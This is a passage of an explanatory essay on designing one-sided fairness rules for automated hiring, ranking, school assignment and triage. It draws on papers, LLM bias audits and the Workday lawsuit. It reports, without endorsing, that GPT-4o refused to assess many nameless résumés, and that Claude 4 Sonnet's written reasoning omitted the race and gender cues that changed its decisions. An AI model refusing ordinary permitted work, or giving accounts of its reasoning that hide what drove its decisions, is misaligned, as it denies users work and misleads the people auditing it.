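Engineers can train a model freely and then check whether it obeys the rule, or choose a design that can't violate it. Two papers from 2020 combined training with checking. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* penalized violations during training, increasing the penalty until the network passed a formal check. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* used a solver to search for pairs of inputs that broke the rule and corrected the model's predictions accordingly, which took a few seconds on standard datasets.

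Checking a finished network can be slow. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that the check belongs to a class of problems, called co-NP-complete, that no known method solves quickly in every case. The paper therefore describes it as reasonable to build the constraint in or to repair violations during training.

The simplest way to build in the rule is to forbid negative weights. A neural network repeatedly multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them through fixed functions. If no weight is negative and none of the functions slopes downward, raising an input can't lower the output. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that constrained networks can approximate any monotonic function if their layers alternate between two kinds of function, which addresses engineers' earlier worry that such networks could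 represent too few patterns. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves a similar result for a design that takes the maximum of several sums and then the minimum of the results.

Models made of decision trees are easier to check because their output is a sum. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) tested a model that predicted ground movement in earthquakes by adding up the outputs of 100 trees. If no tree's output falls when an input rises, the total can't fall, so the solver could check the trees one at a time. Checking the whole model at once took 480 seconds. An employer could use the same method to check that a tree-based hiring model never lowers an applicant's score because of a disability. If one tree fails the check, the model may still follow the rule, because other trees may offset it.

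None of these guarantees limits how many people a bonus may displace.

### Limiting the list

An author who wants a guarantee about numbers can set a minimum for the list itself. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) sets a minimum number of protected candidates for every *prefix* of a ranking (the top one, the top two, the top three and so on), because recruiters stop reading at different points. In the paper's search of a job site for copywriters, women made up 27% of the first 40 results, but the only woman in the first ten was seventh.

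The minimum comes from a statistical test. The author chooses a target share *p* and a threshold *α*. For the top *i* positions, the minimum is the smallest number *m* for which

*F*(*m*; *i*, *p*) > *α*,

where *F* is the chance of getting *m* or fewer protected candidates if each position went to one with probability *p*. Suppose *p* is one half and *α* is 10%, so that filling ten positions is like tossing a fair coin ten times. The chance of two or fewer heads is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, which is too low to pass. The chance of three or fewer is 176/1,024, or 17.2%. At least three of the top ten must therefore be protected candidates, and at most seven may be others.

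| Top positions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum protected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A target of one half therefore guarantees much less than half the places. The test rejects only lists that would be unlikely if the target were being met, so a list of ten with three protected candidates still passes. The guarantee weakens further once the test allows for the number of prefixes it checks, since each check gives a fair list another chance to fail by bad luck. For a list of 40, Zehlike and colleagues lower the threshold for each prefix from 10% to about 3.1%, so two protected candidates in the top ten are enough. A rule's author should publish the table of minimums as well as the target share.

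The FA\*IR algorithm fills the list from the top. At each position it takes the best remaining candidate, or the best remaining protected candidate if the table requires one. Suppose the disabled applicants rank 5th, 8th, 12th and 13th on merit. The table requires one by the fourth position, so the algorithm moves the 5th-ranked applicant up to fourth. It then moves the 8th up to seventh and the 12th up to ninth. The applicant who ranked 10th drops out of the top ten, and three others move down one position each.

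Zehlike and colleagues rank the candidates within each group by merit. They prove that only people outside the protected group can end up below someone less qualified. The design also passes the own-factor test for who gets into the top ten. An unprotected candidate gets in only if they are among the ten best on merit, and a protected candidate who is among those ten always gets in. If too few protected candidates apply, the design can't guarantee the minimum number of them all the way down the list.

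### A floor for one group is a ceiling for the other

With two groups and ten places, the rule "at least three disabled applicants" is the same as the rule "at most seven others". If *n* is the number of disabled people among the ten,

*n* ≥ 3 exactly when 10 − *n* ≤ 7.

Describing the rule as a floor for one group doesn't avoid limiting the other. A floor of three disabled people in ten places leaves seven for other applicants, just as a ceiling of seven would. The two rules differ only if the system can leave places empty. If just two disabled people apply, a flexible floor lets an eighth applicant from the other group take the spare place, but a strict ceiling leaves it unfilled.

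With three groups instead of two, a floor for one group sets a ceiling on the other two combined. Suppose the system must fill ten places and select at least three people over 55. The under-25s and those in between can have at most seven places together, but either group could take all seven. If the rule also sets a floor of three for the under-25s, the middle group can have at most four.

When there are more than two groups, a ceiling on one also no longer sets a floor for any other particular group. If at most four of ten places may go to the middle group, at least six must go to the older and younger applicants together, but all six could go to the young. The ceiling therefore limits the middle group without guaranteeing places to the people the rule is meant to help. A one-sided rule should state floors for the groups it favors and let the ceilings follow from them.

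### Who within each group bears the cost

Setting floors for several factors at once can hurt members of the groups the floors are meant to help. In *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) give an example in which a committee of four is chosen from twelve candidates and must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race.

| | Men's scores | Women's scores |
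|---|---|---|
| White | 99, 98 | 96, 95 |
| Black | 91, 91 | 90, 89 |
| Asian | 87, 87 | 86, 83 |

Ranking by score alone would choose the four white candidates, two men and two women. The highest-scoring committee that meets the floors consists of the two white men, the Black woman with 90 points and the Asian woman with 86, for a total of 373. The committee still has two women, but the two white women, who scored 96 and 95, lose the places they would have had if the system had ignored both race and sex.

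This happens because choosing one Black woman meets both the floor for race and the floor for women, which leaves room for the second white man. The floor for women adds no extra woman to the committee, and both white men keep their places. If the rule protects women against losing places compared with the no-use baseline, this system breaks it.

Yang and colleagues measure the problem by dividing the lowest score accepted from a group by the highest score rejected from it. For women in this example, the ratio is 86/96, or about 0.90. They propose making the lowest ratio of any group as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A committee of the white candidates with 99 and 96, a Black man with 91 and the Asian woman with 86 totals 372, one point less. It includes the best candidates among men, women, white people and Black people.

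In an experiment with 5,110 people from an American medical survey, floors for race and age lowered the total score of the people selected by 28% to 34%. Some groups' ratios fell below 0.1, meaning the system selected people who scored less than a tenth as high as others it rejected from the same group. Balancing the ratios lowered the total score by a further 1% to 7%. Balancing couldn't help every group, and white people did noticeably worse under one version.

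The problem doesn't arise when the floors cover only one factor and the system takes the best candidates from each group. An author who needs floors for two factors should compare the result with a ranking that ignores both, to see whether any protected people have lost places.

### Reserving places

A *reserve* is a set of places for which members of a named group have priority. Its effect depends on how many places it has and when the system fills them.

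Suppose an employer has ten places and reserves three for disabled applicants, who rank 2nd, 6th, 9th, 11th and 13th on merit. If the system fills the reserved places first, they go to the applicants ranked 2nd, 6th and 9th. The other seven places go to the best of those remaining, ranked 1st, 3rd, 4th, 5th, 7th, 8th and 10th, so the employer hires the same ten people it would have hired without a reserve.

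If the system fills the reserved places last, the seven open places go to the applicants ranked 1st to 7th, including the disabled applicants in 2nd and 6th. The reserved places then go to the disabled applicants ranked 9th, 11th and 13th. Five disabled applicants get places instead of three, and the applicants ranked 8th and 10th lose theirs.

In general, let *q* be the number of places, *r* the number reserved, and *N*(*j*) the number of protected candidates among the *j* best on merit. If enough protected candidates apply, the number who win is

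- max(*r*, *N*(*q*)) when the system fills the reserved places first, and
- *r* + *N*(*q* − *r*) when it fills them last.

In the example, these come to max(3, 3) = 3 and 3 + 2 = 5. A reserve filled first is a guaranteed minimum, and protected candidates who would have won anyway count toward it. A reserve filled last adds to the places protected candidates win in open competition.

People often miss this difference. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020), in *Reversing Reserves*, asked 1,013 Americans to choose between pairs of reserve systems. The participants belonged to the favored group and earned money if a simulation admitted them. About 40% of their choices took account of the number of reserved places but ignored the order, and only about 3% followed the best strategy. More educated participants were more likely to ignore the order.

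Policymakers have made the same mistake. Boston's public schools reserved half of their seats for children living within walking distance, as a compromise with families who wanted open choice. The schools filled those seats first, so the reserve did little for local children. More than a decade later, researchers pointed this out and the city abandoned the reserve. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the Boston data, changing the order in which seats were filled had about as much effect as changing the size of the reserve. In 2019, the US government began filling the H-1B work visa's reserve for people with advanced degrees last instead of first, and more of them then received visas, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Subtle Levers That Influence Affirmative Action*.

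A reserve also hides how far the system departs from merit. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) describes a quota as two separate cut-offs, one for each group. If the cut-off turns out to be 80 for most applicants and 74 for disabled applicants, a six-point bonus would have chosen the same people. The rule's author can fix either the gap in points, with a bonus, or the number of places, with a reserve, and the applicant pool determines the other. *A Stable and Strategy-Proof* (2025) combines reserves, quotas and bonus points in one adjusted scoring rule.

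### When a preference hurts the people it favors

In a single list, reserving places for a protected group can't leave it with fewer places, whether the reserved places are filled first or last. But when one system assigns people to several schools or workplaces, a preference can hurt the people it is meant to help. Kojima (2012), in *School choice*, proved that in some situations an affirmative action policy hurts every minority student under any *stable* assignment. An assignment is stable if no student would rather be at a school that has a spare seat for them or has accepted someone with lower priority.

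Suppose North school has two seats and South school has one. Two majority students prefer North, and the only minority student prefers South. Without any policy, all three get their first choice. To help minority students, the authorities limit North to one majority student. The majority student North rejects applies to South, which gives him priority over the minority student. She loses her seat there and has to take the one the limit left open at North.

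In *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013) proposed replacing ceilings on majority students with flexible reserves. If North reserves a seat for a minority student but lets a majority student use it when no minority student wants it, all three students keep their first choice. They prove that for every stable assignment under ceilings, there is one under matching reserves that is at least as good for every student. They also prove that under deferred acceptance, a standard assignment method, a reserve can't make every minority student worse off.

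A reserve can still leave some minority students worse off. In one of the paper's examples, three schools have one seat each, and the first reserves its seat for a minority student. The reserve displaces a majority student, who takes a minority student's seat at another school. That minority student then takes the reserved seat, her second choice. The other minority student stays where she was, so the reserve makes two students worse off and helps nobody. Such cases were rare in the paper's simulations, where on average about 50 times as many minority students gained from reserves as lost.

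Hafalir and colleagues also found a way to rule them out. If each school reserves at least as many seats as minority students would have won there without the policy, no minority student does worse. They suggest estimating those numbers from past years. An employer using one AI to fill jobs at several sites could do the same, but should check the whole assignment against the no-use baseline, since last year's figures may not fit this year's applicants. *UTMD Lecture 1* (Pápai, 2023) describes a weaker standard from Kojima's work, which requires that if a stronger policy changes anything for minority students, at least one of them is better off. That standard still allows others to be worse off, so it isn't enough for a rule that promises never to hurt any disabled applicant.

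### Putting the rule into words for a language model

A language model reads a résumé as text and may return only a ranking, so there may be no formula where an engineer could fix the sign of one input. Wang and Gupta note that their method doesn't apply directly to inputs without a natural order, such as photos or voice signals, and free text raises the same difficulty. An employer can get round this by having the language model produce something an ordinary program can check. In *Talking Trees* (2025), researchers prompted GPT-5 to respect monotonicity when it built decision trees from tables of data. The resulting trees could be inspected, and the researchers tested them on an index from +1, when no test case shows a violation, to −1, when every case does.

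If the language model has to score the applicants itself, the instruction should name the factor, the protected value, the baseline, the permitted favor and its limit. For the employer with three traineeships, it could read:

> 1. This rule covers disability, whether an applicant declares it or the file suggests it.
> 2. It protects disabled applicants. Never lower their scores or ranks because of disability. Other applicants may lose a place because of the points in clause 4.
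> 3. Give each file a separate base score from 0 to 100 on the attached criteria, as if it contained no information about disability. Do not deduct points for a gap in employment.
> 4. Add exactly four points to the base score of each applicant who declared a disability on the form. Do not use disability in any other way.
> 5. If the added points would change the recipient of more than one of the three traineeships, stop and send both rankings to the recruitment manager.
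> 6. Report both scores for every applicant, and name anyone who would have won a place on base scores alone. If you cannot follow this rule, say so and do not rank anyone.

The first clause includes inferred disability because a model can infer it from a medical charity or a specialist school on a résumé. A rule covering only the form would let the model mark people down based on such inferences. The four points go only to people who declared a disability, since an inference may be wrong and applicants can't check it.

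The second clause names the protected value, so C has no complaint under the rule. The sentence about losing a place is there so that the model treats C's loss as an accepted result of the rule rather than an error to correct.

The base score is the no-use baseline. Without it, nobody could tell whether the four points favored the applicant or only reduced a penalty. Scoring the files separately keeps one applicant's disability from affecting another's score. The sentence about employment gaps is needed because removing every mention of disability would also remove the explanation for a gap. If possible, the employer should delete the information before the model reads the file, because a model may not be able to ignore something it has already read.

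The fourth clause needs the word "exactly" because a model that is only permitted to favor disabled applicants has to choose the amount itself. It might give six points to one and none to another, and a disabled applicant can lose a place because of the uneven bonus. An ordinary program can add the points and sort the list more reliably than the model.

The limit is counted in places because four points can displace one person or several, depending on how close the scores are. Among applicants A to F, the points give D the place C would have had, which is within the limit. The clause refers larger changes to a manager instead of canceling the points. If the system canceled them automatically, D could lose a traineeship just because F was also disabled and the points helped them both.

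Because of the last clause, the manager learns C's name and why C missed out. The clause also tells the model to report a refusal, since its developer's rules may forbid the four points.

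## Applying the rule to hiring

A language model that screens job applications may favor or penalize some groups before an employer gives it any rule about them. Researchers test for this with applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Most models they have tested since 2024 would pass a one-sided rule that protects Black and female applicants, and most would fail a two-sided rule.

### Matched applications from Black and White applicants

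In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a method economists had used to test real employers. They took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen models read the applications one at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to call the applicant for a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. Thirteen also judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman.

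If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-coded applicant got a callback, and *c* the number in which only the Black-coded applicant did, the gap is

(*b* − *c*) / 24,024.

For GPT-3.5-turbo this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. In the table, a plus sign means the model favored White-coded names or men, and "n.s." marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Files called back | Race gap (points) | Only White-coded called back | Only Black-coded called back | Gender gap (points) |
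|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
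| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | 871 | 904 | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favored White-coded names and the only one that clearly favored men. The other models, all from 2024 or later, either showed no clear gap or favored Black-coded names and women.

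Suppose an employer's rule forbids penalizing Black or female applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo breaks it, and every later model passes. But nine of the 13 later models fail on race, and ten of the 12 tested fail on gender, under a two-sided rule that also forbids penalizing White or male applicants. Only GPT-5.4-mini shows no clear gap on either. An American employer can't rely on the one-sided result, because Title VII protects White applicants and men too.

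The test also can't show whether a gap arose because Llama-3.1-8B favored Black-coded names or because it penalized White-coded ones. A rule that protects only Black applicants permits both, and telling them apart would require a version of each file with no name.

These verdicts concern averages, and a promise to each individual is harder to keep. Every later model rejected some Black-coded applicants while calling back their White-coded counterparts, from 193 pairs for Gemma-4-31B to 1,460 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-oss-120b has almost no overall gap, yet its answer changed with the name in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7%. Because it called back so few people, more than 40% of the White-coded applicants it chose had a Black-coded counterpart it rejected.

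Race may not explain all of these reversals, since a borderline application might also change from "no" to "yes" if one Black-coded name replaced another. Whatever the cause, the model's good average doesn't help an applicant who doesn't get a callback.

### Age, and more realistic instructions

Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in a pair the same age, so their results don't help an employer who wants to protect older people. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) did vary age in an older study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, which tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as job offers, loans and visas, in which "yes" was always the better answer for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450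 questions.

They compared each group with a 60-year-old white man. If *p* is the model's probability of answering "yes" for a member of the group and *p*₀ its probability for that man, the group's score is the average of

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)).

A score of zero means equal treatment, and a score of +1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Claude 2's scores were positive for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and negative for people over 60. The model would therefore have passed a one-sided rule protecting women, non-white people and older people on gender and race, but failed it on age.

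Several added instructions reduced these differences. One of the best told the model that discrimination was illegal, and another told it to decide as if it had never seen the person's protected traits. These brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. But such instructions remove advantages along with penalties. An employer who wants to help Ana because of her age could use one to get a score that ignores age, then have an ordinary program add five points to her score.

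Later research casts doubt on how well the instructions work. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four ways of telling models not to discriminate. They worked with a bare résumé and a simple prompt. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details came from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

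Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptance to candidates in the top 10%. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

All the gaps favored Black and female candidates, so they would not have violated a rule against penalizing those candidates, even though the models had not followed an instruction to ignore race and gender. A one-sided rule that fixes the size of the favor, like the sample rule for the traineeships, would catch this.

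Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal calculations. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated, for example, Black from White candidates. While the model read a résumé, they set its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. The midpoint acts as a neutral value for race, much like entering the same answer in every applicant's disability field. An employer who rents a commercial model can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals.

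### Why studies disagree about the direction

A model can favor women in hiring but men in pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models about résumés that differed only in name or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire the women, but most of them offered women less money. The average pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old.

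Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar gap in pay. They turned 2,484 résumés into male and female versions for six racial and ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. As a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for the male versions, though the same model had favored women by 1.85 points in the callback test by Gao and colleagues.

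The wording of the résumés explains part of that contrast. Keita and colleagues described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because people often do. When both versions had the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A rule that covers only the name would miss the effect of the adjectives.

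In a study of Japanese hiring, the country made less difference than the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with instructions in Japanese and 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Together, the models rated women 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, although men hold most management posts in Japan and a model that copied local practice might have favored them. The difference was clear in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore gender made no significant difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, but GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the résumés without names.

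Nobody has established why many newer models lean toward women and Black applicants. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that the people who rated the model's answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or that the model had learned too broad a lesson from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. The second explanation would fit the penalty for age if fewer of those examples concerned older people, but the study did not test this. Gao and colleagues also suspect changes in training. Karvonen and Marks ruled out a simpler explanation, that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps. When they deleted those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same.

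Some of the disagreement may have little to do with race or gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* found that models that retrieve résumés for a job can be as sensitive to edits unrelated to the applicant's identity as to a change of race or gender. An employer therefore needs test results for its own model, prompt and task. It also needs a rule that specifies whether it covers pay as well as selection.

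### Comparing candidates or rating each one alone

The format of the question matters too. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that any difference between the résumés would cancel out. Across 70 professions and 30,690 decisions, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised this to 58.9%.

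When the models rated the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10, the gap almost disappeared. Women received slightly higher ratings overall, but no single model showed a significant difference. The two results are compatible because a slight leaning can leave two candidates with the same rating of 8 but still decide who gets the job when the model has to choose between them. An audit that allows ties may find a smaller gap for the same reason.

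Rating candidates one at a time can still favor one gender. The models in the Japanese study rated candidates this way and scored women higher. Claude 3 Haiku also judged one file at a time in the callback test, where it favored women by 5.80 points. According to *Fragile Preferences* (2025), a growing number of researchers recommend comparing candidates because they consider relative judgments more consistent and more human-like. But separate scores make a one-sided rule easier to inspect.

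The order of the files also affects comparisons. The models Rozado tested chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a stronger effect than gender had. If an employer permits a small preference for older applicants, listing them second could cancel it. Running each comparison in both orders reduces the problem.

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado had 20 models choose one of two people for something good, such as a promotion, or something bad, such as a layoff. The models chose women for 56.4% of the good outcomes, but chose almost equally for the bad ones, picking men 51.3% of the time. A rule about being selected would treat being chosen for a layoff as a benefit, so the rule has to name the outcomes that count as harm.

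### When the interview slots run out

Rozado's comparisons had one place for two people, so favoring one candidate meant rejecting the other. The callback test had no limit on callbacks, so a model could approve both applicants. Real screening often starts without a limit, as in the callback test, and ends with candidates competing for a place, as in Rozado's comparisons.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 40 reach the pass mark. The employer then gives disabled applicants four extra points, and two more people pass. If the recruiter can interview all 42, nobody loses an interview because of the extra points. If there are only ten interview slots, whether anyone does depends on how the recruiter fills them.

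With a lottery, each of the original 40 would have had a chance of 10/40, or 25%. Their chance is now 10/42, or 23.8%. Together they lose

40 × (10/40 − 10/42) = 0.48 interviews,

and the two newcomers gain the same amount. In general, if *n* people pass without the favor, *k* more pass because of it, and a lottery fills *m* slots, then the favor moves *km*/(*n* + *k*) interviews, provided that at least *n* people were already competing for no more than *n* slots.

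If the recruiter instead takes the ten highest scores *without* the extra points, the two newcomers come last among the 42 and get no interview. Nobody loses a slot, but the newcomers gain nothing from the favor. If the recruiter uses the scores *with* the extra points, the favor may instead help someone who didn't need it to pass. A disabled applicant who ranked 12th might rise to ninth, and the person who ranked tenth would lose an interview.

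A model with a high pass rate leaves most of the selection to the next stage. With 1,000 applicants, a model that accepts 91% of files, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, leaves 910 people for that stage. GPT-oss-120b, at 13%, would leave 130. Telling a model to accept only the top 10% doesn't produce a shortlist of 100, because a model that sees one file at a time can't compare it with the others. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when Karvonen and Marks gave it that instruction.

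An employer who wants to favor some applicants without displacing others should therefore count the slots at every later stage. This works only if there is room for all *n* + *k* people, or if the employer adds slots for the extra *k*. Otherwise, the employer should state in the rule that other applicants may lose an interview, and which scores it will use to fill the slots.

### The Workday lawsuit

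An American court is considering a large case about AI screening. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

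Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case against Workday in 2024. On May 16, 2025, she preliminarily allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On June 22, 2026, she allowed most of the plaintiffs' later additions to the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs may use California's discrimination law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. They may also argue that the software screened out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. The judge dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

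By September, the plaintiffs were seeking a class action, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence the AI features scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both matters on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

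After *Cline*, the federal age claim, like the disability claim, rests on a one-sided law, while the race and sex claims rest on laws that protect everyone. Showing that its software favored older applicants would help Workday against the age claim and create no new federal age claim. Showing that the software favored Black applicants would help against the existing race claim but could invite claims from applicants of other races. Claims under California law depend on how courts read the state's statute.

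Workday says its technology looks only at qualifications, not at protected traits, which describes a two-sided rule. It also says it tests its tools to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". If "protected groups" means only minorities, women, and older and disabled people, this test is one-sided and would not detect illegal favoritism toward minorities or women.

The case also shows why an employer needs records. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. An employer that deletes ages to keep the AI from using them will find it hard to prove later that it treated older applicants properly. It can avoid this problem by storing ages separately, where an inspector can read them but the AI can't.

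### Outreach, tie-breaks or scores

An employer can limit favors to finding applicants, breaking ties or adjusting scores. These limits have different effects on the six applicants for three traineeships. Without any favor, C gets the last traineeship with 80 points, and D, who is disabled, just misses out with 77.

With outreach, the employer advertises through a disability organization, and a seventh applicant, G, who is disabled, applies and scores 82. The AI ranks everyone without considering disability and selects A, B and G. C would have been selected without the outreach, but loses the place to G, who scored higher. Outreach doesn't help D. It could even hurt disabled people who had already applied, since G would also have displaced C if C were disabled. The employer should therefore promise to treat each file fairly, not promise a particular chance of success.

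A tie-break changes nothing here if the AI reports exact points, because no two scores are equal. If the employer groups scores into bands of five, C and D both fall between 76 and 80, and a tie-break gives D the place. The employer has to tell the AI to report ties, because an AI that must choose between tied candidates will break the tie itself. Rozado's results suggest that it may do so by gender or by the order of the files, and the employer would not see the reason.

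The four-point score bonus gives D the place even without a tie, and an inspector can see exactly what the rule changed.

| Where the favor applies | Who takes C's place | C's complaint | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | G, with 82 points | The employer invited a stronger rival | That the AI ignored disability when it ranked the files |
| Tie-breaks, in bands of five | D, with 77 points | The bands hid a three-point lead | How the employer set the bands, and who broke the tie |
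| Scores, with a four-point bonus | D, with 77 points before the bonus | Someone with a lower base score won | That D received exactly four points and C lost none |

In American hiring, a capped score bonus is the most direct choice for age and disability, because it helps people who have already applied and leaves a clear record. Outreach followed by a ranking that ignores race and sex is a safer place to start for those two traits, although the Justice Department objected even to Colorado's exemption for widening an applicant pool. The employer should also check any AI that does the outreach. Fetch, one of the Workday features in dispute, finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. A tool like this could leave older people out before anyone scores their files.

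## Applying the rule to triage and organ allocation

Seven patients are waiting for a nurse who needs ten minutes with each of them. If the nurse sees them in order of arrival, the first doesn't wait and the last, Tom, waits 60 minutes. The hospital's AI moves Tom to the front because he is disabled. Tom then waits 60 minutes less, and each of the other six waits ten minutes longer. The total wait is 210 minutes in either order.

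Waiting time is therefore zero-sum, like the places in a hiring round. Health is not, because ten minutes matter little to someone with a sprained wrist and a great deal to someone having a stroke. Let *w*ᵢ be the harm that each minute of waiting does to patient *i*, with Tom as patient 7. Moving him to the front changes the total harm by

10(*w*₁ + … + *w*₆) − 60*w*₇.

This is negative, so the move reduces total harm, whenever a minute's delay hurts Tom more than it hurts the other six on average. If treatments differ in length, treating patients in descending order of *w*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ does the least total harm, where *t*ᵢ is the length of patient *i*'s treatment. A shorter treatment moves a patient forward because it delays everyone else less.

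### What counts as harm in a queue

Suppose the hospital's rule protects disabled patients, and Rosa, who is second in line, is also disabled but gets no priority for it. Her wait rises from 10 minutes to 20 because the AI used disability in Tom's favor. The AI has broken the rule if harm means losing rank or time. If harm means worse health, whether it has broken the rule depends on Rosa's condition, and it hasn't if she only has a sprained wrist.

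An inspector can check patients' ranks and waiting times in the hospital's records, but a rule based on them would block many moves that harm nobody's health. A rule based on health would allow those moves, but it depends on the AI's prediction of how a delay will affect a patient, which may be wrong.

A compromise is to set a safe waiting time for each level of urgency. Suppose the third patient must see the nurse within 25 minutes. She would have waited 20 minutes in the original order and would wait 30 with Tom at the front, so the AI can't put him there. It can put him fourth, which shortens his wait by 30 minutes and adds ten minutes to the wait of each of the three people behind him.

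Organ allocation rarely allows such a compromise. Two people can't share one kidney, and the person who doesn't get it may wait years for another or die waiting.

### When age or disability predicts the benefit

Doctors often need to know a patient's age or disability to judge a treatment, because either may affect whether the treatment works and how long its benefit lasts. Hiring is different, because an employer can usually judge an applicant's skills without knowing their age. The US kidney allocation system estimates how long adult candidates would live after a transplant from their age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. The 20% with the best estimates get priority for the kidneys likely to last longest. Age counts against older candidates for those kidneys because it predicts survival.

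The own-factor test is harder to apply to patient files. If an inspector deletes a patient's lung disease but leaves the other findings, the new file may describe a patient who couldn't exist. Even if the new file is plausible, the AI may have a good medical reason to treat the two versions differently.

The inspector can instead compare patients who stand to benefit equally. If *e* is the expected benefit of treatment, such as the chance of surviving, a rule that protects disabled patients requires

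*p*(disabled, *e*) ≥ *p*(not disabled, *e*) for every *e*,

where *p* is the chance of getting the treatment. This lets the hospital prefer a patient with better prospects but not a patient whose only advantage is having no disability.

The rule's weak point is the accuracy of *e*. If the hospital underestimates how well disabled patients do, the AI can penalize them even while treating everyone with the same *e* alike. Kidney doctors in the United States made a similar error with race, and correcting it took a national review of old laboratory results.

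### Laws against valuing some lives less

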